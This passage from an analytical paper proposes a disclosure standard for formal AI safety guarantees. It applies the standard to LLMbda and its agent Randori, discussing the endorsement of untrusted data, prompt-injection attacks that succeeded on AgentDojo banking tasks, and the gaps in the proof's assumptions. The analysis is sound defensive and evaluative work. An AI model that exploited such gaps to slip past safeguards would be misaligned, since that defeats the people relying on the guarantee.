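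Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every complex record that obeys the policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem is about proving that a record both obeys the policy and is complex, and the complexity is the part that cannot be proved. If the policy is that a car never exceeds 50 km/h, for example, a program can check a log of a million speeds by comparing each one with 50, however random the log is.

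Other theorems rule out a universal verifier but leave open whether a particular system can have a useful guarantee. No tool can decide the correctness of every program, but developers need a proof only for their own program, which they can design to be easy to verify. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that when a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, even simple forms of the problem are NP-complete. This suggests that no method is fast in every case. But checking the robustness of neural networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers succeed on many of them.

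### A standard of disclosure

A developer who claims a guarantee for an AI system should publish enough for an outsider to judge each premise. Seven items would cover the failures described so far:

| Item | What to publish | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The proved statement in plain words, next to the formal one | Proofs about WPA2 kept the key secret but did not cover its reinstallation |
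| Scope | The exact version, settings and conditions of use | Ariane 5 reused software whose limits suited Ariane 4 |
| Assumptions | Each assumption with the evidence for it, or the word "untested" | Boeing assumed that pilots would react at once |
| Trusted code | Everything the proof takes on trust, including steps the verifier skipped | Nobody had run the verifier on a false lemma in libcrux |
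| Tests | Every attack and test, including failed attacks, with an estimate of its power | One statistic exposed PrivDPR's privacy leak and another did not |
| Testers | Who ran the tests, who paid them and what access they had | HACMS attackers had the source code but could not attack physically |
| Voiding conditions | Events that would end the guarantee, and how users would learn of them | A new attack broke SIKE within an hour |

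The most important evidence for a guarantee is the evidence for each of its assumptions. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false. If four assumptions each have a 1 percent chance of being false and a fifth has a 20 percent chance, the total is at most 24 percent. Making the first four certain would reduce it only to 20 percent, so the developer should work on the fifth. Nobody can know these numbers exactly, but a tester can use rough estimates to decide where to start.

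Scope should include a way to tell whether the proof applies to the system in use. Dickson points out that the buyer of a machine cannot easily check that it matches the one in the proof, and that the user of an online chatbot cannot check at all. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic methods for linking a proof to a particular system, though these require trustworthy hardware. A developer can at least publish a digital fingerprint of the verified software, so that anyone with a copy can check whether it matches.

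Attackers can use such a list to decide where to look, but so can friendly testers, which is why the seL4 project publishes its assumptions. A company could delay publishing details of an unrepaired fault while still stating that the guarantee doesn't currently hold.

A more serious objection is that developers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Nobody checking the WPA2 proofs would have found "the client never reinstalls a key" on a list. The standard therefore asks for independent attacks as well as a list, and for tests of the whole system as well as its parts. Companies could also use a long list as an excuse after an accident, by pointing to an assumption buried in it. Stating the property and the weakest assumption in plain words on the first page would make this harder.

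### How it fits into a safety case

This disclosure covers less than a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already require safety cases in several industries, including nuclear power. Dalrymple and colleagues want one for advanced AI, and they accept both theoretical arguments and tests as evidence. A disclosure would support one part of that argument. The safety case must also explain why the proved property matters and address dangers the proof does not cover.

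Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a strict form of safety case. Developers using it are expected to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. The voiding conditions in a disclosure are defeaters that could appear later. Bloomfield and Rushby also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one, so the disclosure should state the power of each test.

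### The standard applied to LLMbda

Garby and colleagues proved a theorem about an AI agent's software, which makes their work a good test of the standard. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, and its interpreter is written in Lean. Every value carries labels for whether it is secret and whether it is untrusted.

The property is that secrets do not affect public results, and untrusted text does not affect trusted results, except by changing whether a program finishes. If a program fails to finish in 2 percent of runs whatever the secret is, this exception can make a public result at most 2 percentage points more likely with one secret than with another.

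The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a language model writes during a run. But a program can "endorse" untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. The theorem then still guarantees that secrets are protected, but not that untrusted text has no influence. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets its language model choose what to endorse, though only before the model receives any outside data.

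The guarantee assumes that each tool labels its data correctly and that the language model's reply depends only on the conversation it receives. The second assumption would be false if the company running the model let it use information from earlier conversations. A tester could check for this by planting a fact in one conversation and seeing whether the model can report it in a new one.

The interpreter relies on Lean, its compiler, and unproved code that sends each conversation over the internet and returns the reply. The proofs treat this networking code as a fixed mathematical function, so they would not reveal a bug that mixed up two users' conversations.

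Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tasks, both with GPT-5.2. These two successes don't refute the theorem, which allows for endorsement. Garby and colleagues also tested a version without endorsement and saw no successful attacks, but they used only two other models, and no attack had succeeded with those models when endorsement was allowed either. The comparison therefore can't show whether endorsement caused the two failures.

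The benchmark is also a weak test of how LLMbda tracks labels. CaMeL without its policies let through only 5 of 622 attacks, so few of the attacks require such checks to stop them. A more direct test would run one program twice, with different secrets but the same replies from the language model, and compare the public results. This is easy to set up because the interpreter already accepts replies as an input. If both runs finish and the public results differ, the software does not match the theorem.

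Garby and colleagues ran these tests themselves. They offer the Lean code on request, so an independent team could repeat the tests and design attacks aimed at endorsement.

The guarantee would no longer hold if a new tool labelled its data wrongly, if the model's provider added a memory shared between conversations, or if someone replaced the interpreter with an unverified one. A soundness bug in Lean could also undermine it, so it would be worth rechecking the proofs with a current version of Lean.
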